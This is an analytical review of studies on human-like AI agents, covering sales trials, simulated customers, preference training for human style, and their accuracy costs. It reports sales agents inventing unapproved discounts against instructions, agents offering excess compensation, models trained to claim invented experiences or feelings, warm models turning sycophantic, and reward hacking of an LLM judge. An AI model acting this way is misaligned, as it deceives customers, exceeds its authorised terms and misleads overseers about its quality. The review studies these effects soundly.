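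The trial also compared what the three kinds of seller did in their conversations.

| Behaviour | Javo | GPT-5.2 | Human staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about needs before recommending | 82% | 61% | 81% |
| Tied the recommendation to a stated need | 78% | 58% | 72% |
| Resolved an objection | 60% | 39% | 57% |
| Proposed a concrete next step | 88% | 68% | 78% |

Javo sold more than GPT-5.2 and also behaved more like the staff. But the sales techniques it shared with the staff are useful whoever uses them, and nobody rated how human the agents seemed. The trial also didn't vary the techniques separately, so they may not have caused the extra sales. The averages don't show whether the satisfied customers were the ones who bought something.

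Two details make the comparison with staff less certain. The plan allowed Javo's rate to be up to 10% below the staff's, but the results report a limit of 7%. Javo met both limits, since the estimated difference ranged from 5% worse to 6% better, but the plan wasn't registered, so outsiders can't check when the limit changed. People who choose to write to a named employee may also differ from those who choose to write to an AI.

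Both AI agents told visitors they were AI, so if the results are right, Javo matched the staff without passing for human. Disclosure had a much larger effect in Luo and colleagues' (2019) field experiment on loan renewals, which Tannenbaum cites. When customers could take the chatbots for people, the chatbots sold as well as proficient workers, but telling customers about the bot before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because customers in 2026 are more used to AI and the products were different.

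### Winning the sale by breaking the rules

An outcome measure can also reward the wrong behaviour. *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu et al., 2026) introduces SalesLLM, in which models try to sell financial services and consumer goods to simulated customers. Half of the score comes from a classifier that estimates how willing the customer is to buy at the end of the conversation, and half from an LLM judge's assessment of how far the deal progressed. In Chinese, the best models scored 6.74 out of 10 with a customer played by GPT-4o, compared with 6.33 for human salespeople with at least a year's experience.

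The agents occasionally invented discounts to win a sale, although they were instructed to keep to the information provided. Such an offer might well persuade a customer to buy, which would raise the score. In a real shop, the company would have to honour a price it never approved or disappoint the customer. Su and colleagues call some plausible but unscripted details "beneficial hallucinations". In one of their examples, DeepSeek-Chat tells a runner that their size is in stock, although the runner hasn't mentioned a size. That conversation scored 8.5, while GPT-4o got 4.2 for one in which it kept asking questions and never recommended a shoe.

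Pressure doesn't always raise the score. When a simulated customer, a model trained on human sales conversations, wanted time to think about a fitness tracker, one agent offered a limited-time discount and warned that stock was running low. The customer told it to stop sending messages, and the score fell from 4.74 to 3.80. GPT-4o, the other simulated customer, tended to respond politely to such pressure. The choice of customer also changed the ranking. Across 15 models, English scores with the two customers correlated at only 0.24, so a model could score well by suiting one simulated customer without being better at selling to people.

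Javo's training is another case where choosing a model by simulated sales scores alone would favor the version that is worse at following rules. A version trained without examples of following store policy scored 7.13 on SalesLLM, slightly higher than the full version's 7.01. But it completed only 58% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, compared with 73% for the full version.

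Agents that handle complaints can take a similar shortcut by offering money. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated complaints in which the customer reveals the details gradually. In one analysis, Qwen3-32B first offered compensation in its opening reply 92% of the time, when it had less than a fifth of the facts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so 31% of the time. In retail complaints, customers accepted Qwen's solution 94% of the time and DeepSeek's 86% of the time, but Qwen offered about 63% more compensation, and an LLM judge scored its handling of the complaints lower. The researchers note that such conversations can stay polite while the agent gathers little information about the problem.

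To prevent this kind of gaming, Tannenbaum's trial set limits on unsupported claims, pressure tactics, returns and complaints, and allowed no unauthorised offers. Auditors found three such offers by GPT-5.2 and none by Javo. If the trial had measured only sales, a purchase won with an invented discount would have counted as a success.

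## Training models to seem more human and what it costs

Training a chatbot to raise its human-likeness score favours any change that raises the score, including those that make the chatbot less useful. Rewarding a sales agent only for purchases carries the same risk.

### How the score can rise while answers get worse

Suppose that a chatbot's human-likeness score, H, is a weighted sum of style and competence:

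$$H = w_s s + w_c c$$

Here s is the share of replies in a convincingly human style, c is the share with a correct answer, and w_s and w_c are the weights judges give to each. Correctness gets some weight because a reply that misses the point seems less human. But judges in Turing-type tests mostly look at style, so suppose w_s is 0.7 and w_c is 0.3. If s is 0.50 and c is 0.80 before training, the score is 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.59.

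Now suppose that a certain amount of training could raise either s by 0.30 or c by 0.05. The change in style would add 0.21 to the score and the change in competence only 0.015, so training will mostly change the style. If the new style also makes replies shorter and vaguer, and correct answers fall from 80% to 65%, the score becomes

$$H = 0.7 \times 0.80 + 0.3 \times 0.65 = 0.755$$

The score has risen from 0.59 to 0.755, although 15 more answers in every 100 are wrong. The gain in style would outweigh any loss in c smaller than 0.70, so the score would still improve if correct answers fell almost to 10%. If the weights were swapped, the same change would lower the score from 0.71 to 0.695, and training would not reward it.

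These numbers are invented, and a human style doesn't have to cost any correct answers. "Leave at 1:15 and you'll be fine" is both casual and right. But training can trade usefulness for human-likeness in at least four ways:

- **Brevity that drops content.** Short replies seem more human, and the easiest way to shorten a reply may be to leave out a warning or a condition.
- **Feigned ignorance.** Nobody knows everything, so a model can seem more human by claiming not to know something it could have explained.
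- **Invented experiences.** "I nearly missed my train last week too" is a natural thing for a friend to write, but it is false when a chatbot writes it.
- **Imitated errors.** Typos do little harm, but wrong sums and popular misconceptions are human too. Turing expected a machine to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes for this reason.

When a model feigns ignorance or imitates errors, judges treat the missing or wrong answer as a sign that they are talking to a person. This makes w_c negative in the formula, so training lowers competence even if the style stays the same.

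If the judge is a language model, training can also exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Echo-N1* (2025), researchers tried to make a model talk more like a person by using an existing language model's verdicts as the reward. The reward kept rising because the judge mistakenly gave high scores to strange outputs, so the researchers decided to train their own judge.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* reports a similar problem. The judge's rewards rose throughout training, but the model got no better at predicting what people said next in real conversations. It had learned to write long replies with explicit reasoning, which the judge scored highly but people rarely write in everyday dialogue. So training doesn't always shorten replies, and what goes wrong depends on what the judge rewards. The researchers avoided the problem by training the model directly to give real human replies a higher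 probability.

### Casual answers against formal ones

In *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, Çalık and Akkus (2025) trained three small open-weight models with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Llama 3 405B wrote the training questions, and the 70B version answered each one twice. Çalık and Akkus prompted it to chat like a friend, share stories, crack jokes and not mention being an AI in one answer, and to use a formal, professional tone in the other. In all 10,884 pairs, the casual answer counted as the better one.

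To limit side effects, Çalık and Akkus used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Training took less than four hours per model on two graphics processors.

Volunteers then saw answers from a trained model and the original model side by side and chose the more human-like one. The table shows the trained model's share of the votes, followed by benchmark scores before and after training.

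| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-Nemo (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model chosen as more human-like | 89.6% | 89.5% | 79.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 74.1 → 65.0 | 75.9 → 72.8 | 63.8 → 54.5 |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 28.2 → 28.0 | 34.9 → 34.5 | 29.7 → 32.7 |
| Hard maths (MATH Level 5) | 8.7 → 8.5 | 0 → 0 | 5.9 → 7.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 1.2 → 0.8 | 5.5 → 6.5 | 5.4 → 5.0 |
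| Multi-step reasoning (MuSR) | 1.6 → 2.0 | 8.5 → 8.4 | 8.5 → 9.4 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 29.6 → 30.0 | 36.5 → 37.8 | 28.0 → 28.0 |

Çalık and Akkus conclude that the models lost no noticeable accuracy, because the average score fell by only 0.2 to 1.2 points. (Llama's six scores imply a fall of 1.5.) But within that average, two of the three models lost about nine points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. A model that has learned to open with small talk and end with a question may break such rules more often.

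Most of the other benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, whose scores hardly depend on how a model writes. They show that the models kept their knowledge, but not that they still use it well in a chatty reply. The hard maths test requires written answers, but both versions of Qwen scored 0 on it, so it can't show whether training harmed Qwen's maths.

The 90% figure also needs some caution. Çalık and Akkus collected 2,000 votes, enough to rule out chance, but shared the link mainly in student communities. Most voters were high school students who were generally not native English speakers, and they may differ from other users in what they think sounds human. Çalık and Akkus also compared each trained model only with its original, so the result doesn't mean that 90% of people would take its replies for a person's.

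The original models often revealed that they were AI by writing that they were only language models. The training data taught the new versions to avoid this, partly by inventing personal experiences. In one pair, the preferred answer passes on advice from "my grandma", while the rejected one explains that a language model has no personal experiences. In another, the preferred answer to someone struggling with meditation includes "I've been there too". On these pairs, DPO rewards the model for making false statements about itself.

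Not every pair works this way, and in one the preferred answer describes its author as a chatbot. But the 500 test questions came from the same procedure as the training questions, which deliberately included questions about personal experience. A model that invents personal experiences has a large advantage on such questions. Çalık and Akkus don't separate them from the rest, so it isn't clear how much of the 90% comes from a more natural style alone.

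### HAL and the traits of people in Turing-type tests

*HAL* tried to identify what makes people recognisable before training a model to copy it. It gave GPT-5 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's three-party tests, one with a person and one with a machine. GPT-5 had to pick the person and list its reasons in general terms. It was right 65% of the time and produced thousands of reasons, many of them duplicates. Grouping them produced a list of 32 traits.

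GPT-5 then rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on every trait, without seeing the other one. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, learned how much weight to give each trait when predicting whether the speaker was human. The researchers kept the 16 traits with the largest weights, which lowered the accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.1%. The human-likeness score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{16} W_i A_i + b$$

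where A_i is the rating for trait i, W_i is its weight and b is a constant. The table shows half of the traits.

| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies without over-explaining | 1.37 |
| Small typos, uneven punctuation and informal grammar | 0.71 |
| Lowercase texting style | 0.47 |
| Occasional impatience, ending the chat quickly | 0.26 |
| Admitting not knowing instead of inventing details | 0.12 |
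| Staying on topic and steering the conversation | −0.18 |
| Natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

Raising the rating for brevity from 2 to 5 adds about 4.1 to the score, which multiplies the estimated odds that the speaker is human by about 60. The same increase in the rating for admitting ignorance adds less than 0.4. None of the 16 traits is about giving a correct answer, and staying on topic slightly lowers the score. In terms of the earlier formula, almost all the weight is on style.

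The weights describe only what separated people from machines in these games, so a negative weight on natural phrasing doesn't mean that people lack it. Some of the language models had instructions to use slang and sound like a young person, so an especially idiomatic witness may have been more likely to be a machine. The score also worked on a set of medical role-plays, where conversations with human patients outscored those with GPT-3.5 in about 91% of possible pairs.

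For training, the researchers invented 1,800 patients visiting a doctor and had eight models write seven conversations for each. GPT-5 scored every conversation. Two conversations about the same patient became a training pair if their scores were far enough apart, with the higher-scoring one marked as better. The researchers used the resulting 7,175 pairs to train seven open-weight models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using DPO. The score rose for all seven, but larger models didn't consistently gain more than smaller ones.

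To see whether people noticed, the researchers asked 69 participants to play a doctor and talk to two chatbots, both playing the same patient. Participants said which one seemed more human and how sure they were. A "likely" choice counted as three-quarters of a win. The table gives the results from 326 comparisons.

| Model | Win rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B trained with HAL | 61.78% | 1557 |
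| Qwen2.5-14B original | 53.62% | 1519 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.29% | 1424 |

Much of both Qwen models' win rate comes from beating GPT-4o-mini. The Elo ratings imply that the trained version would score only about 55% against its original, far below the 90% that Çalık and Akkus report. One likely reason is that the original Qwen already had a persona prompt telling it which patient to play, so it was less likely to say it was a language model. With just over 200 comparisons per model, chance may also explain some of the difference.

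The participants' own criteria overlapped with the traits. Of the 55 who described their criteria, 24 mentioned natural conversation, 22 brevity, 18 recognisable marks of AI such as long dashes, 17 excessive politeness or formality, and 11 imperfections. These criteria are also nearly all about style, which suits the task because a patient doesn't need to give expert answers.

*HAL* reports that training largely preserved the models' other abilities, but the evidence covers only emotional intelligence. On the EQBench3 benchmark, the three smallest models improved, in one case from 33.7 to 46.8, while most of the larger models lost up to 2.4 points. The 70B model scored 58.75 before training, but the paper gives its score afterward as both 56.65 and 59.95, so it is unclear whether the model improved. The researchers didn't test instruction following or factual accuracy, where a strong preference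 for short replies might do more harm.

The replies changed most in brevity, as expected from its weight. The trained model's conversations also became more alike on several traits, including follow-up questions. Real patients vary, so a model can move closer to the average person while its conversations, taken together, become less like those of a group of people.

### HAL as a talking patient

Between February and July 2026, some of the same researchers tested the HAL-trained model in a system that teaches doctors to talk to patients. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026), 59 clinicians and students each had two conversations of 3 to 10 minutes with a video avatar. The HAL-trained model generated the avatar's words in one conversation and GPT-4o-mini generated them in the other, in random order.

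| Question | GPT-4o-mini | HAL | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which seemed more natural and human-like? | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Which would you use in future? | 46% | 31% | 24% |

The ranking from the text-only test reversed, by a margin too large to be explained by chance. Hasan and colleagues suggest that the voice, the avatar's behaviour, delays, the prompts or turn-taking changed how participants perceived the words. The researchers ran HAL on a rented server and used GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, so one may have responded faster than the other. Some of HAL's training also can't help in speech, because listeners can't hear lowercase letters, and a voice system that reads out a typo or an unfinished phrase may sound broken.

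The system also used an LLM judge to score how well the trainees communicated, including whether they showed empathy. The judge's scores agreed with the human raters' average about as well as individual raters' scores did. Trainees averaged 0.437 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.438 with HAL. The true difference is unlikely to exceed 0.036 in either direction, about half the average improvement from a trainee's first conversation to the second.

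One patient seemed clearly more human than the other, but this difference had no measurable effect on how well trainees performed. Two short conversations can't show what would happen over months of practice, or whether trainees would do better with real patients afterwards.

### Training models to say that they have feelings

*Enhancing Human-Like Responses* and *HAL* mostly changed how a model writes, whereas Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, changed what a model writes about itself. They prepared 100 questions such as "Do you fear death?" and used 90 to train five small models. Each model wrote several answers, and its original version rated how strongly the answers expressed feelings, intentions and self-awareness. Reinforcement learning then used these ratings as the reward.

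After training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote that it felt anxious about its existence ending. The trained models still said they were AI when someone asked directly, so this training didn't teach them to pass as people.

Further training of any kind tends to lower a model's benchmark scores somewhat. To separate that from the effect of human-like training, Ishikawa and colleagues also trained each model in the opposite direction, rewarding the answers that expressed the least feeling. They repeated both kinds of training five times. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between the human-like version and the version trained in the opposite direction.

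| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −1.9 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | −1.7 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Reading questions, some without an answer (SQuAD2.0) | −1.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Correct answers when users may state an opinion | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +1.6 |
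| Changed its answer after "Are you sure?" | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +1.6 | +2.9 |

TruthfulQA scores fell for all five models. The benchmark's questions cover things that many people get wrong, so a model that answers as people do will make more mistakes. Scores on instruction following and reading fell clearly only for the smallest model.

The effects on yielding to users were mixed. The human-like versions answered correctly slightly more often in a test where users sometimes suggested an answer, right or wrong. But when a user doubted an answer the model had given, the human-like Gemma and Llama models changed it more often, while the Qwen models showed no clear change. Changing an answer isn't always bad, because the original may have been wrong.

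Several of these results would make sense if the human-like versions were more likely to commit to an answer. In all five models, the human-like version gave an explicit answer more often. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the human-like versions did worse when the question didn't contain enough information to answer and better when it did, which is the pattern a model that always answered would show.

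The losses are small, and they are hard to interpret because Ishikawa and colleagues compared the human-like versions with the reverse-trained ones rather than the originals. Training a model to deny having feelings might make it more careful about facts in general, which could explain part of the difference in TruthfulQA scores. All five models are also far smaller than the ones most people use.

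### Ordinary post-training makes models less like people

Most developers train models to follow instructions, reason correctly and please users, not to be human-like. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measures how this training affects a model's resemblance to people in psychology experiments. The paper introduces Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from 208,021 participants containing almost 26 million responses.

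In one experiment, participants saw strings of letters and pressed one key if the string was an English word and another if it wasn't. One participant correctly accepted "bloodshed" but rejected "seaplane", which is a word. A language model reads the transcript up to that point and gives a probability to each key. Its error for that response is

$$\text{NLL} = -\ln p$$

where p is the probability it gave to the key that the participant actually pressed. A model that gave the mistaken key a probability of 0.30 has an error of 1.20, and one that gave it 0.05 has an error of 3.00. A model can therefore know English perfectly and still score badly, because it has to predict people's mistakes.

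Binz and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with post-trained versions of the same models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people's behavior better. The losses from post-training were small, with an average Cohen's d (the difference divided by a standard deviation) of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

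The loss is larger in newer models. For instruction-trained Qwen models it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models improved from one generation to the next. The models' single most likely answer also matched people's choices less often than before post-training, so the loss can't be explained only by models being too sure of their answers when people are inconsistent. The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. In reasoning, post-training rewards correct answers, while people often rely on rules of thumb.

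Predicting behaviour in this way is different from seeming human to a judge. A persona prompt made GPT-4.5 much more convincing in the three-party Turing test, but in work by Binz and colleagues, giving a model details such as a participant's age, nationality and education made almost no difference to how well it predicted that person's responses (between −0.02 and 0.02). A model can write convincingly as a 19-year-old and still make choices that few 19-year-olds would. Base models, the best predictors, are also awkward to chat with because nobody has trained them to hold a conversation.

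Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, explain mathematically why training on preferences can have this effect. Suppose a model already gives each reply y as often as people do, with probability p_human(y). Preference optimisation aims for a new set of probabilities:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here r(y) measures how much people prefer the reply, a smaller β lets preferences change the model more, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose people answer a question briefly 50% of the time, at medium length 30% and thoroughly 20%. If readers prefer thorough answers, the factor e^(r/β) might be 1, 2 and 4 for the three lengths. The products are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and dividing each by their sum, 1.9, gives new shares of 26%, 32% and 42%. A person could have written any of these answers, but the model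 now gives thorough ones about twice as often as people do.

This happens unless readers like all the answers equally. Yuan and colleagues confirmed the effect in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using answers people had written on Reddit and Stack Exchange. Models trained with extra weight on popular answers were worse at predicting new human answers than models trained with equal weight on all answers. Models trained with extra weight on unpopular answers were also worse, as were the models from all 40 runs with randomly assigned weights.

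DPO moves a model towards whatever the preferred replies have in common, which can exaggerate human traits instead of reproducing their normal range. This helps explain why Yuan and colleagues got limited and inconsistent results when they used DPO to favour human answers over a model's own. On Stack Exchange, the model's answers became shorter than people's. Training the model directly to imitate human answers worked much better. Its answers became harder for a classifier to detect and closer to human answers in length and variety, even on a website that the model hadn't seen in training. The study didn't measure whether the answers were still correct.

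### Whether the cost is avoidable

Small models account for some of the losses. In the work by Ishikawa and colleagues, only the 0.6-billion-parameter model got clearly worse at following instructions. The training data also matters. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to match the mix of answers people give. After training on survey questions about political opinions, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell in nearly all of the topics shown. After training on questions from *Family Feud*, a game show that asks for popular answers to everyday questions, the score rose. But the *Family Feud* model had learned to write so briefly that it left the punchlines off its jokes and cut short about a third of its stories.

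Better data and larger models don't completely prevent the loss in task quality. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten with more empathy, informal language and validation, but the same content. They then trained five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the new replies. Warmth is only one part of human-likeness, but developers often want it.

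The warm models had an error rate 7.4 percentage points higher on average across questions about general facts, medicine, misconceptions and conspiracy theories. When users said they were sad, the gap grew to 11.9 points. The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Their replies were shorter, but that explained less than half a percentage point of the difference in errors.

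Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so training on rewritten replies doesn't by itself explain the warm models' errors. In the human text that models learn from, people who want to be kind often avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns to sound kind may also learn to avoid contradicting people.

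These results don't prove that every human-like style makes a model worse at its tasks. *HAL* rewards brevity and typos more than sympathy, and nobody has tested the HAL-trained models on questions like these. Song and colleagues trained models on AnthroDial's criteria, which don't include whether an answer is correct. *HumT DumT* made a model's tone less human-like, and some of the model's benchmark scores rose while others fell.

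Training a model to seem more human has to make it less accurate only if the aim is to reproduce what people do, including their mistakes. To predict the participant who rejected "seaplane", a model has to give the wrong answer a high probability. Conversely, Yuan and colleagues point out that rewarding correct answers makes a model less like people whenever people are wrong. If the aim is only a natural manner, a developer can require correct answers as well.

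The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on school maths problems, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who ran only those two tests on the warm GPT-4o would have found nothing wrong. The errors appeared when Ibrahim and colleagues asked open questions, and they were more frequent when the person asking was sad or already believed something false.

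## Uses in which resembling a person is the task

Human-likeness is part of task quality when the model's job is to do what a person in a particular position would do. A company that tests a maths tutor on simulated pupils needs pupils who get things wrong, so a model that solved every problem immediately would be useless as a pupil, even though its answers would be correct. Similarly, a simulated patient shouldn't describe symptoms like a doctor, and the characters in AnthroDial lose points for knowing too much.

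Models often fail to imitate people because they are too capable. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites studies in which simulated pupils and searchers showed a "curse of knowledge": they couldn't set aside the model's knowledge. Models are also often too tidy and helpful, which matters most when a simulated user tests another system.

### How a simulated customer tests an assistant

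In τ-bench and τ²-Bench, a language model plays a customer who asks the tested agent for help. The customer has a name, a goal and some private facts. In one τ²-Bench task, the customer, Yusuf Hernandez, wants to exchange a fleece jacket for a red one with a half zip. He also wants to change his default address to one in Washington, DC. He won't type out the address, but it appears in an old order.

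A very cooperative simulator might give Yusuf's name, email address and both requests in its first message. A real customer might write "need to exchange a jacket" and mention the address ten minutes later, so the agent has to ask for details and keep track of them. If the agent needs to ask four questions and handles each answer correctly 95% of the time, it will handle all four correctly in only 81% of conversations (0.95^4). The cooperative simulator removes that risk, which inflates the agent's score.

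Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with 451 people who played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models tested as customers made the agent look better than it did with people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%.

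To score each behaviour, the researchers compare the simulator's value M with the human value H:

$$\text{Dice} = 100 \cdot \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

For politeness, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. An overall index averages scores for four kinds of behaviour, for how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people, and for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The people were also playing assigned roles, so the 92.7 doesn't represent customers with problems of their own.

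An agent can do better or worse with simulated customers than with real people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded with a simulated customer. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, the agent succeeded with 39% of American participants. On tasks it had failed in all five simulated attempts, it succeeded with 31%. Part of that second difference is expected, because tasks chosen for repeated failure would probably go better on any new attempt.

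The simulator's error also varied with the customers' dialect. The simulated success rate, averaged over the six levels, was 50% by design. This was close to the agent's success rate with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) but much higher than its rate with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%).

A lower success rate for the assistant doesn't prove that the simulated user is more realistic. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes UserLM-8b, a model trained on the users' side of about 344,000 real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o's success rate on coding and maths tasks was 57.4% when UserLM-8b played the user and 74.6% when an ordinary assistant model did. Naous and colleagues attribute the drop to more realistic users. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent, which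 makes it hard for the real agent to help. They attribute the low success rates with such simulators to the simulators' poor instruction following.

### Personas evolved to resemble real customers

A persona prompt seems an obvious way to make simulated customers less cooperative. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote one for GPT-5-mini based on their findings, some behaviours became more human-like, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) instead uses an automated search to find personas. A language model repeatedly edits a program that writes personas, in four steps:

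1. The program writes up to ten personas for a task. Each is meant to change how the customer communicates but not what the customer wants.
2. A simulator plays each persona in a conversation with an agent.
3. Software measures 19 features of the customer's messages, such as their length, how often they push back, and how many details the first one contains.
4. A language model reads the best and worst conversations and writes a critique, which guides the next edit.

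The score for each version of the program is

$$M = \lambda_h P + \lambda_b B$$

P is the average probability a classifier assigns to the customers being human. B measures how well the personas together cover the range of real customers. The two weights add up to 1. Without B, the program could score highly by writing ten versions of the same convincing, angry customer.

The evolved simulated customers wrote 11.4 words per message on average, close to the human average of 9.2 and far below the default simulator's 54.6. Sixteen annotators read transcripts and marked each customer as "human", "bot" or "not sure". They marked the evolved customers as human 80.4% of the time, real people 80.0% and default simulated customers 46.5%. With only 87 conversations, the true rates for evolved customers and real people could differ somewhat, but the improvement over the default is clear.

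These customers can pass as human and still provide an unfair test. One evolved program tells some customers to "withhold at least 50% of what is asked for". One persona in the task with Yusuf's jacket is a frustrated retired teacher, whom the classifier gave a 97.5% probability of being human. Its instructions are to "forget" that the new jacket needs a half zip. Real people forget things, but if this customer never mentions the zip, the agent can't produce the expected result, and the failure still counts against the agent.

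The researchers argue that the friction comes from the human data, because a search that started with polite, patient personas reached similar scores. But in that search they kept the same instructions for the model that writes the critiques. Those instructions list overly cooperative behaviour as a weakness, so they may have caused some of the friction.

To see whether agents benefit from practising with these customers, the researchers trained a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model on successful conversations. They tested it on retail tasks with the default customer and with another research group's four difficult customers, who were sceptical, incoherent, impatient or confused.

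| Conversations used for training | Success with default customer | Average success with difficult customers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 18.1% |
| Default customers | 67.5% | 21.3% |
| Default and evolved customers | 75.0% | 25.0% |

The choice of customer affected the score far more than the training did. The untrained agent succeeded in about two-thirds of tasks with one customer and fewer than a fifth with the others. When evolved customers were added to the training, the agent completed three more of the 40 test tasks with the default customer, and did no better with that customer on airline tasks.

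In a live test, 36 people held 239 chats with the two trained agents. The agent trained with evolved customers succeeded in 36.4% of its chats and the other in 29.5%. The difference of 7 percentage points, which the paper describes as a 23% increase, could be due to chance with so few chats. The test may also have favoured the first agent, because the interface suggested replies to participants throughout the chat and always included a resistant one. Participants thought the task had been completed in 63% and 56% of the chats, respectively, so their impressions were again a poor guide to success.

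### Convincing messages and conversations that don't end

An earlier approach tested whether a model could predict what a particular user would write. *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) gave nine models a real user's first message and the chatbot's reply, then had them generate the user's next message. Using 46 prompts and 2,000 English conversations, it collected 828,000 generated messages and compared them with the real ones on 21 measures of vocabulary, grammar, meaning and style.

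The simulated user messages had low similarity to the actual ones for every model, and the choice of prompt affected similarity more than the choice of model. But people who tried the same task did no better, except on grammar. A user could reasonably write many different things next, so a simulator can be realistic without predicting the actual message.

The models' failure to end conversations is more informative. They continued 87% to 99% of the time, and all of them predicted endings worse than chance, while people did better than chance. Developers can't use a simulated user that never gives up to find out when an assistant is losing real users.

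In *DialogueForge*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) scored whole conversations for human-likeness. One model played the user, starting from a real opening message, and GPT-4o mini played the chatbot. GPT-4o then judged whether the user was an AI. The researchers also fine-tuned three small models to play the user. The table shows how often the judge found no sign of an AI user on one dataset, before and after fine-tuning.

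| Model playing the user | Up to 6 messages | Up to 12 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% → 56% | 4% → 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% → 78% | 27% → 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 27% → 40% | 11% → 15% |

Fine-tuning helped all three models, but every system tested had a lower pass rate in longer conversations, including GPT-4o, which lost 6 points. This is partly because a longer conversation gives the user more chances to write something unconvincing. If the two halves of a 12-message conversation were independent, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B would pass about 61% of the time (0.78²), which matches its actual pass rate. The original model would pass 53% of the time but passed only 27%, so its messages probably became less convincing as the conversation went on.

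Length made much less difference when the judge could compare each conversation with a real one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the comparison let the judge identify most simulated users even in the short conversations.

GPT-4o passed in more than 90% of the short conversations, slightly more often than real users did. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure task completion, but they noticed that many simulated users hadn't finished their task when the conversation reached its limit. A simulated user can therefore score very well on human-likeness in a conversation that doesn't show whether the chatbot can do the job.

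### Simulated shoppers and customers who leave

Researchers who want to know what people will buy need simulators that make similar choices. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, asked 40 people to each find two products with Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then repeated the tasks as each person's "digital twin", working from a description of their background, personality and shopping habits.

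| Measure | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to Rufus per session | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Recommended products opened | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Related questions asked | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Satisfaction with the chosen product, out of 5 | 4.5 | 3.97 |

The twins completed the tasks in about as many messages as the people, and their decisions to buy or not matched the people's with an F1 score of 0.9 out of 1. But every person chose something, so a twin that always bought would have matched perfectly. The result therefore can't show whether the twins would recognise a product their human counterpart would refuse.

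A person and their twin chose the same product in only one session in 80 (1.3%). Amazon sells so many monitors and jackets that two people would often choose differently too. But the twins' choices were less varied as a group, with 45% duplicates compared with 23% for people. The twins also explored more options before choosing but were less satisfied with the result.

The twins' comments would have given Amazon an incomplete picture. People complained that Rufus showed them clothes for the wrong gender or fewer options than an ordinary search. The twins mostly praised its efficiency and rarely mentioned frustration. The paper is inconsistent about whether people or twins more strongly preferred Rufus to ordinary search, so that comparison isn't usable.

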